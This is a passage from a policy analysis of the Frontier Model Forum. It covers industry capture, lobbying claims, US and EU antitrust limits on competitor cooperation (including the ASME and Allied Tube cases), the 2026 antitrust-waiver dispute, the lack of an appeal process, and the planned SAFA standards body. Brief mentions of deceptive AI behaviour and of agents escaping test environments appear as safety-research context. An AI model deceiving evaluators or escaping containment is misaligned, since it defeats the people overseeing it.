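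The first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients for work including biological safety tests and methods for detecting deceptive behaviour. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, which put another organisation between the companies and the researchers. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over. That November, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety research.

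*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a similar problem in outside evaluations, which developers currently choose and pay for. It warns that this "issuer-pays" model has failed before. One of its alternatives is based on the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review the institute's research, independently of the sponsors and each other. The paper concludes that funders and project reviewers should be separate.

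By that standard, the fund became less independent when the Forum took over, even though the Forum did so because Meridian closed, not to gain control. The Forum may use outside reviewers, but its annual report does not describe how it chooses grantees.

The known results so far count somewhat against the charge of capture. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images that tests whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The test's harder format showed a gain from o1 to o3 that the easier format had missed. A company looking only for reassurance would not have wanted that result. But one test isn't enough to tell whether the fund turned down projects that would have been more uncomfortable for its sponsors.

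### Testing the charge against the texts

Vague wording alone is weak evidence of capture, because immature science could also explain it. A better test is whether the Forum declined to recommend something that would have been easy to do, safe, and useful to outsiders.

In two of its 2025 reports, the Forum didn't ask members to publish their reasons for going without an outside check or to disclose how much remaining risk they accept. Neither disclosure would help an attacker much. Both omissions benefit the Forum's members, and the difficulty of measuring risk doesn't fully explain them.

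The text on biological thresholds is the best evidence against the charge of capture. The Forum stated that "significant" has no agreed definition and printed its members' thresholds side by side in an appendix, so anyone can see how they differ. A trade body that wanted to make its members look consistent would have left out that appendix. The Forum also published the argument about risk creep, which exposes a weakness in the baselines of three of its members.

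These admissions show that the Forum discloses some awkward facts, which counts against a charge of concealment. They count much less against a charge of leniency, because they don't show that the Forum's texts restrain anyone. A company can agree that "significant" is undefined and keep applying its own meaning, as it would if the Forum had said nothing.

The Forum has also been less candid about risk creep when advising government. In September 2025, three months after the Forum published its warning, its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended that NIST's draft standard for AI testing "elaborate on marginal risk approaches". A short comment can't cover everything, and this one links to the report containing the warning, but it explains the advantages of comparing a model with existing alternatives without explaining that risk can build up when every developer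 does so.

Federal agencies were already using the idea of marginal risk, so the Forum did not introduce it to government. In an earlier comment, from September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) quoted NIST's draft guidance, which already told developers to compare a model with "other machine learning models and digital tools". Another federal agency had defined marginal risk by name. The Forum asked NIST to make the connection between its guidance and that term explicit. It also acknowledged that absolute risk may be the better measure for some harms to society, such as bias.

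Another test is to compare the Forum's texts with an outside group's work on the same subject. The STREAM reporting standard leaves companies less discretion than the Forum's texts do over how much to publish about the way they brought out a model's abilities, while still protecting dangerous details. The group behind STREAM also had interests, since some of its members worked for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from greater demand for testing.

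Forum members seem to keep some promises better than other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the US government. The six Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other ten averaged 40.7%, with every member scoring higher than every non-member. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies join only to avoid scrutiny. But the Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, so the difference may have existed before they joined. Companies that signed the commitments earlier also generally scored higher. The study doesn't test whether the Forum's definitions are strict enough.

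### Knowledge and outside experts

The Forum's best defence is that its members know things nobody else does, because they have the unreleased models, the records of attempted misuse and the staff who know how to get the most out of a model. Academics working alone might produce a stricter definition that no tester could apply. In its comment on the testing standard, the Forum presented its advice as based on members' technical expertise and the consensus in its own reports.

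This is a good reason to consult the companies, but not to let them decide everything. An engineer can explain how much a model improves a novice's chance of success, but whether society should accept that improvement is not an engineering question.

The members' knowledge has limits too. In its *FMF Response* (2025) to the White House's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the US government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN threats "that does not exist outside of government". It called for more public investment in testing, including at NIST and the national laboratories. This counts against the charge of capture, because better-equipped officials would depend less on the companies. However, the evaluations the Forum had in mind were voluntary, so a developer could still decline one.

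Outside experts also contribute to some of the Forum's work. Its biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies, and the meetings informed three briefs, including the one on thresholds. There is no sign that the experts had a vote, and the Forum hasn't described in its annual report who chose them or what happened when they disagreed with members. One indication is the brief on reporting tiers, where the Forum put many experts' wish for fuller publication in a footnote.

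### Whether the Forum lobbies

The Forum states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". This matters for the charge of capture because a 501(c)(6) organisation may lobby, and lobbying is the main activity of many trade associations.

Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, repeated the claim to the subcommittee on 4 June. He said he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and aim to inform the debate instead. Later in the testimony, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public might gain access to information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.

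Some of this is sensible advice. A new institution takes time to build, and companies may hesitate to warn one another if they fear breaking the law. But telling Congress which kind of institution to favour is advocating a policy, even without naming a bill. Google, a Forum member, also had its own witness at the hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026).

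The Forum's statement is probably true in the legal sense. The federal law on lobbying disclosure excludes testimony to congressional committees and written comments in public proceedings, which are the main ways the Forum is known to have addressed the government. The Forum's first tax return is also consistent with the statement. The Forum ticked a box for organisations whose only lobbying spending was in-house, which on the standard form means $2,000 or less, and possibly none. However, the return covers only the year to June 2024, before the earliest comment on the Forum's publications list, which dates from that September.

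The Forum tries to influence policy, though in everyday language "does not engage in lobbying" suggests otherwise. In its 2024 comment, it urged NIST to warn more clearly about the pitfalls of "excessive transparency" in evaluations. A year later it recommended that NIST's testing standard draw on the Forum's own technical reports and "similar emerging practices", and suggested submitting the resulting draft to the international committee that writes AI standards. If NIST and that committee followed the advice, definitions that six companies had developed together could become part of a global standard without anyone lobbying a legislator.

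Capture through expertise works in this way, so a policy against lobbying offers little protection from it. The Forum publishes its comments, which makes this kind of influence easier to trace than influence through private meetings. Anyone can compare what the Forum asked NIST to write with what NIST eventually wrote. The Forum's annual report contains no similar record of what members and outside experts asked for while its briefs were being drafted.

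## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

The companies that develop the Forum's definitions together are also competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. That could be why the Forum describes and recommends but doesn't set binding rules. Holding its members to a fixed definition of "significant uplift" might protect the public, but it might also let six large companies decide together which AI products reach the market.

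### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, has prohibited contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement, so if Google and Microsoft each decide alone to delay a model, neither breaks section 1, even if each knows what the other is doing.

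Courts judge most agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or keeping products off the market. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have brought the same benefit. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They don't examine the effects of these agreements, because such agreements almost always do harm. Under either approach, those who lost money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

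Good intentions about safety are not a general defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. By the same reasoning, AI developers could argue that a shared test helps customers compare products, but not that competition in AI is too dangerous to allow. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the case arguably prevents agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with benefits to safety.

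### Four possible agreements

The next table applies these rules to four hypothetical actions by the Forum's members. A court's answer would depend on the facts.

| What the companies do | Example | Probable treatment | Main danger to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a shared definition | Uplift means the difference between success rates with and without the model | Rule of reason, and seldom a problem | The definition suits only the members' products |
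| Agree on a common threshold | A rise of 10 percentage points is significant | Rule of reason | Smaller developers can't afford the trial needed to measure it |
| Agree not to release models past the threshold | All six hold back any such model | Possibly condemned outright, as a limit on output | Customers lose products that some company would have sold |
| Shut out a rival that refuses | Members stop selling computing power to a developer that rejects the threshold | Possibly condemned outright, as a boycott | The rival loses something it needs |

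Companies that share a definition or a threshold each remain free to sell what they like, unless they also agree on what happens when a model reaches the threshold. A firmer commitment to act makes the threshold more useful to an auditor, but it also makes the agreement look more like a restraint of trade.

The wording of the commitment could decide the third case. A court would probably examine the effects of a promise to release such models only with a particular filter, which resembles an ordinary product standard. A promise to train nothing more powerful for a year is much closer to a plain limit on output. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly notes that each company can pace its own models but that a coordinated slowdown "may raise greater concerns".

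A precedent for the fourth case is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), in which a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, would violate section 1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to other AI developers, so they could cut off a rival in much the same way.

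### How ASME became liable for an interpretation

The closest case to the Forum's work is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), which concerned a single letter interpreting a safety code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was a non-profit with more than 90,000 members. Its codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted its code for boilers and pressure vessels. Because a boiler that runs low on water can explode, one paragraph of that code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a gauge.

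McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its version used a floating bulb that fell with the water level. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the surface can dip below the probe for a moment while the overall level is safe. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to allow for this. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel.

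John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. After Hydrolevel won the contract, he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent it. As was routine, ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who answered it himself. He treated his answer as "unofficial" and so avoided consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

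Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. He was wrong, because a probe placed high enough would still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of Hardin's letter and added a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After a newspaper described Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped draft the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel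 then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The other defendants settled for $800,000 in total, but ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court awarded more than $7 million, which the appeals court found excessive. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability 6–3, and the case then settled for $4.75 million.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because Hardin had acted with "apparent authority". Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME. The majority reasoned that if ASME could escape liability by staying ignorant, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. It also held that ASME's non-profit status did not shield it from liability.

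Justice Powell dissented. He pointed out that ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to a potentially crippling award. He feared that ASME might protect itself by no longer answering questions. But ASME had already begun publishing its written answers. It corrected some and offered to reconsider others if new information emerged.

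### What carries over to the Forum

The Forum's non-profit status won't protect it either, and it could be abused in a similar way. Suppose an auditor asks the Forum whether a start-up's way of measuring biological uplift matches the industry consensus. An employee of a rival developer drafts the answer, the Forum sends it under its own name, and the start-up loses a customer. If the employee wrote the answer to harm the start-up, the Forum could be liable even though its staff didn't know the motive.

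The risk from the Forum's existing briefs is much smaller. They describe thresholds and practices in general and don't call any company's product unsafe. Unlike the ASME code, they haven't been adopted by 46 states. Hardin and James also acted in bad faith, and the Court noted that the case did not involve a "good-faith interpretation of an ASME code reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". An honest definition of "significant uplift" with published reasons would therefore be much easier to defend than Hardin's letter, though the Court didn't say that good faith would make it lawful.

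The Forum's scheme for scoring jailbreaks puts it in a situation closer to ASME's, because each score applies to a particular attack and could affect how customers see the attacked product. If the Forum scored attacks on non-members' models, it would need to keep those companies' competitors from deciding the scores.

### A packed meeting over plastic pipes

Even people who follow all of a standards body's rules can break antitrust law. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run wires through steel pipes, and Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, proposed allowing those too. An expert panel approved the proposal, but the association's members could still reject it by majority vote at their annual meeting.

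Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. They spent more than $100,000 on membership and other costs. One recruit was the wife of a sales director. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had gotten around the rules without breaking them.

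In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability by seven votes to two. The jury had found that the company acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipes were unsafe, but had still subverted the association's standard-setting process. Allied Tube claimed the legal protection companies have when they lobby government, but the Court refused to treat a private association as a legislature. It said that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. It also said that safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent bias from members with a financial interest.

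Each company director on the Forum's board already works for a developer, so nobody needs to pack its meetings. A similar dispute could arise over open models, whose developers can't monitor how they are used because anyone can download them. If the Forum's members agreed that every adequate set of safeguards must include monitoring, they would exclude open models much as the steel companies excluded plastic pipes. The members might sincerely believe that open models are dangerous, and they might be right, but *Allied Tube* suggests that sincerity would not excuse a biased process.

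### The 2004 act on standards bodies

Congress reduced the legal risk to standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's work on standards under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work also has to pay a successful plaintiff only actual losses and costs, not three times the losses. The act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one, so it could apply to an honest version of Hardin's letter.

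To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Forum would probably fail on at least openness and balance, because only large developers that meet its criteria can join, and they all have similar commercial interests. Any consensus recorded in its papers would not be enough, because the act requires more than agreement among existing participants. The Forum would also need a formal way for outsiders to appeal.

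Even if the Forum qualified, the act would protect the organisation and not the companies taking part. Amazon or OpenAI could still face triple damages for what its employees did in a working group. The same law protects some joint research and production ventures, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial for companies that want to slow development together.

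Members could instead take the Forum's definitions to INCITS, an accredited standards committee with the kind of procedures the act requires. INCITS already has a project under way to turn frontier AI frameworks into a formal standard. Members would argue for their definitions there alongside outsiders, which would be slower, and they might lose some of the arguments.

### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standardisation agreement normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. Nobody has to comply with the Forum's papers, and they probably meet the fair terms condition because anyone can read and use them for free. The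 Forum's membership rules make it difficult to meet the condition that anyone affected can take part.

If an agreement fails these conditions, the Commission would look at its actual effects rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Those effects are probably small for a non-binding brief. But the third condition gives the Forum a legal reason to keep its papers voluntary in Europe too.

### Sharing warnings and acting on them

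Since the Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, members have also had to consider what they may tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities of concern. The US Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar question in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's summary, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical information about threats unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished such information from prices, output, costs and strategic plans.

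Warnings about weaknesses and threats fit that policy well. If Anthropic tells Google how attackers got past a filter, both can repair their products and still compete. Sharing information about a capability of concern is more sensitive. Suppose a developer warns its five rivals that its unreleased model can find unknown software flaws. The warning is useful for safety, but it also previews a competitor's product, and a rival might change its own release date in response. The companies could reduce this problem by sending such warnings only to safety staff who have no say over releases.

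In February 2026 the Forum published *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief on copying a model through its outputs. By April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss that project but said such cooperation in AI was "certainly something that we monitor".

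Distillation raises harder antitrust questions than ordinary hacking because the copier may become a competitor. When companies tell one another which patterns of use reveal a copying campaign, this resembles sharing information about other cyber threats. If they also agree to cut off the same customer, they come closer to a boycott. It would be safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself whether to close the account.

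A similar division between warning and acting applies to the subjects of the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A report that agents escaped from a test environment reveals little about future products and could help other developers prevent the same accident. Responding together carries more antitrust risk, because an agreement by all six companies to suspend similar models, even for a week, would limit output.

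Some evidence suggests that legal doubt has held members back. Meserole asked Congress for antitrust guidance, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Neither the request nor the newsletter identifies a specific warning that a company withheld, so it is hard to tell how much information members have kept from each other because of this doubt.

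### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. He compared this work to safety cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

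Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the three companies' talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Developers probably don't need a waiver to compare tests or definitions, but they have much more reason to want one before discussing how fast each should develop AI.

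Officials doubted that either kind of cooperation needed an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which sounded to him like "moat digging", an attempt to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Smaller companies also objected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was over "who writes" the guardrails. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

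The Justice Department was more open to giving guidance. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Koenig (2026) called that exemption "broad" in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whereas Amodei had called his "narrow".

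Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a smaller exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal would cover much of what the Forum's members already share, but not a joint limit on releases.

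Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The consumers present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. These are only allegations, and public calls for a slower pace don't necessarily amount to an agreement. The Forum is not a defendant, but the lawsuit gives its members a reason to be careful about what they say, including when they ask for legal advice in public.

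The White House accord of 29 September encouraged further cooperation. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But official encouragement doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to raise petrol prices.

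The agencies also had no general guidance in place on cooperation between competitors, having withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the Chamber's November survey, most of the experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. One expert supported the idea but doubted that "today's antitrust agencies" would handle the matter well.

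Guidance and letters of this kind give limited protection. According to Mondaq, they affect only how the agencies use their discretion. A court may find them persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

### Explanation or excuse?

Antitrust law explains part of the Forum's caution. An award the size of the original judgment against ASME would be more than twice the Forum's operating revenue for fiscal 2025. Vague definitions also help the members legally, because a plaintiff would struggle to prove that companies had agreed to limit output through a word that each of them interprets for itself. The biological thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in wording and baseline, although AI Central claims that the three companies "publicly commit to common capability thresholds".

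The loss of the federal guidelines explains much less of the vagueness in the Forum's briefs. The Forum published its 2024 brief on the components of frameworks a month before the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and that brief is as vague as most of the later ones. The agencies had promised in the guidelines not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held up to 20% of a market, but the Forum's members probably held too large a share to benefit.

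Fear of antitrust law justifies some of the Forum's omissions better than others. It is a strong reason not to organise a joint promise to hold models back, and some reason to avoid a common figure for significant uplift, especially if measuring it would take a trial that only the largest companies could afford. But it is a poor reason for leaving the May 2025 table of thresholds out of date, or for not recording which members disagreed about the risks that frameworks should cover. The Forum could also ask each company to publish how much remaining risk it accepts, without suggesting a figure itself. Companies might then move towards the most permissive figure published, but they can already compare one another's published thresholds.

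The Forum could go further without asking anyone to restrict a product. It could recommend measuring uplift as the difference in success rates against a stated baseline, and let each developer decide how large a difference requires action. This would be a shared definition, which is the least risky of the four acts. In 2025, the Forum said developers couldn't yet set limits on risk because measurement was poor and wider debate was needed. It did not cite antitrust law as a reason.

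Members that want a firmer definition but fear breaking the law can ask the Justice Department to review the proposed text. The September lawsuit makes such a request less comfortable, but asking whether six companies may agree on a definition is much less incriminating than asking whether they may slow down together.

ASME's experience also suggests that a standards body can give specific answers without taking on undue antitrust liability. After a dishonest interpretation exposed it to millions of dollars in damages, ASME kept interpreting its code and published the answers. The stronger lesson of *Hydrolevel* is that a company shouldn't rule on a competitor's product. If someone had to decide whether OpenAI had read its own framework correctly, antitrust law would be a good reason to exclude Google and Anthropic, but it wouldn't be a reason to let OpenAI decide.

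## Appeal and enforcement in the Forum and in the proposed standards authority

If neither a developer nor its rivals should decide what the developer's framework means, an outsider who disputes the developer's reading has to appeal to someone else. Suppose a Forum member publishes a safety report saying that its model raised novices' success rate in a laboratory trial from 10% to 20%, and concludes that this was not significant uplift. A biosecurity researcher at a university reads the report, disagrees, and wants someone to correct the company.

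### Objecting to a member's reading

She can write to the company, but its staff would be judging an objection to their own decision. She turns to the Forum instead because its brief on biological thresholds is the closest thing to a shared definition.

At the end of its June 2025 report on risks and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum invited comments from "researchers and organizations interested in further refining and harmonizing the implementation of safety frameworks". Comments go to a general mailbox, which the Forum's *Contact us* page also gives for questions about partnerships. The invitation covers the Forum's text, not the conduct of its members, and includes no promise to reply or to publish what people send. The researcher might get a thoughtful answer, but the Forum would break no stated rule by ignoring her.

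The Forum has been a little more formal with its new scheme for scoring jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Outsiders at least know how long they have to influence the draft, but the comment period doesn't help someone who thinks, a year later, that a company has scored a jailbreak too leniently.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have a complaint procedure. In March 2026, its website menu had entries for governance, funding, publications and membership, but none for complaints or appeals. The Forum's list of publications contains no ruling on whether a member used a term correctly. The Forum may settle some objections privately, but other researchers can't learn from answers that aren't published.

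The Forum might still punish the company by ending its membership. Its published criteria cover admission, and a company that reads "significant" very leniently can still meet all of them. The Forum's bylaws may allow it to expel a member, as trade associations' bylaws often do, but directors who work for the members would presumably make the decision. The same six companies were still members in June 2026.

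The Forum would struggle to uphold the researcher's objection even if it wanted to rule on it. Its brief states that "significant" has no agreed definition and that developers must use their judgement. The company used its judgement, so it hasn't broken any rule the Forum could point to.

Some objections would be much easier to decide. OpenAI's biological threshold compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI used 2026 chatbots as the baseline instead, anyone could show the mistake by quoting the framework. An appeal process would help with a dispute like that immediately, but it wouldn't help the researcher until somebody had decided how to measure uplift and how much is too much.

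Outside the Forum, she could write to California's attorney general if the company had adopted its threshold to comply with state law. But the attorney general isn't required to act on her letter, and would have to interpret the same undefined word to do so.

### The federal criteria for standards bodies

Circular A-119, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last revised in 2016, describes how a private group should write standards. Under the circular, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A group that produces such standards needs the five features that the 2004 act on standards bodies also relies on.

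| Criterion | What the circular asks for | What the Forum does |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part without discrimination, under transparent procedures | Admits only large developers; invites some outside experts and accepts comments by email |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates | Has a board of members' representatives; doesn't appear to have appointed the advisory board it once planned |
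| Due process | Written public procedures, notice, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections, and a fair way to resolve conflicts | Set a comment period for the jailbreak scheme; shows no general drafting procedure on its website |
| Appeal | Impartial handling of complaints about procedure | Shows no appeal process on its website |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of objections | Reports where members agree, but seldom who disagreed or why |

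The Forum can't meet the first two criteria without becoming a different kind of organisation. But it could meet the due process criterion without admitting new members, by publishing its drafts, the comments it receives and its replies, and it would lose little by doing so.

The circular's criterion on appeals also falls short of what the researcher needs, because it covers only procedure. She could appeal if a standards body ignored her comments while drafting a definition of uplift, but not if a company later misapplied that definition. Meeting all five criteria would therefore make the Forum fairer in how it writes definitions, but it wouldn't give the Forum the role of judging how companies use them. Many standards bodies leave that job to inspectors, certifiers and courts.

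Government agencies can still use the Forum's papers even though they fail the criteria. Agencies can consult any source, and the circular allows them to use other private standards. But the circular's preference for voluntary consensus standards gives an agency no reason to adopt the Forum's definition of a term. The case for adopting the same definition would be stronger if it had first gone through INCITS.

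### Why the Forum might refuse to judge

The Forum can fairly answer that it never offered to judge anyone. It called its June 2025 report "a survey of common risk taxonomies and thresholds", and surveying companies doesn't create a duty to discipline them. METR also surveys safety policies, and nobody expects it to hear appeals.

The Forum has also said that people other than developers should help decide how much risk is acceptable. If it ruled that a 20% success rate was tolerable, a trade body would be making that decision alone.

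Binding powers would also have drawbacks. If a sentence in one of the Forum's papers could lead to a penalty, members' lawyers would fight over it, and the papers would probably take longer to produce and might be vaguer. Members could also leave, and Meta seems the most likely to, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products. If it left, it might also stop exchanging warnings with the other five members, and those warnings may protect the public more than a stricter definition would.

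These are good arguments against letting the Forum impose penalties, but much weaker ones against letting it answer questions. The researcher could ask the Forum whether a model that saves novices time, but doesn't help more of them succeed, counts as giving uplift, much as engineers sent ASME questions about its boiler code. By publishing an answer, the Forum wouldn't bind anyone or condemn any company's product.

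A body without legal powers can also put pressure on a company. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary programmes can use companies' expertise without overburdening them. It addresses some recommendations to the Forum.

The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit power stations and grade them. The chief executives of other operators learn the grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums, so a bad grade is embarrassing and expensive. The institute keeps its findings confidential, so an outsider with an objection would learn little from them. It also works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. The Forum has no inspectors,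 and no insurer or comparable federal regulator backs it.

The importance of appeal and enforcement depends on whether developers and governments use the Forum's interpretations of safety terms, and so far there is little evidence that they do. Giving the Forum the power to punish companies would be excessive for such a small problem.

Publishing objections is still worthwhile, because it has to happen before anyone relies on a definition. If a California court used a Forum brief to determine the industry consensus, it would probably never hear about an objection to the brief that the researcher had sent by email. But if the Forum had published her comment and its reply, either side could show that the supposed consensus had been disputed.

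### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members want to create a body whose role would go beyond description. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. ETV Bharat reports that he was open to either a partnership with government or an industry-run body.

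Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei published his September essay on pacing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

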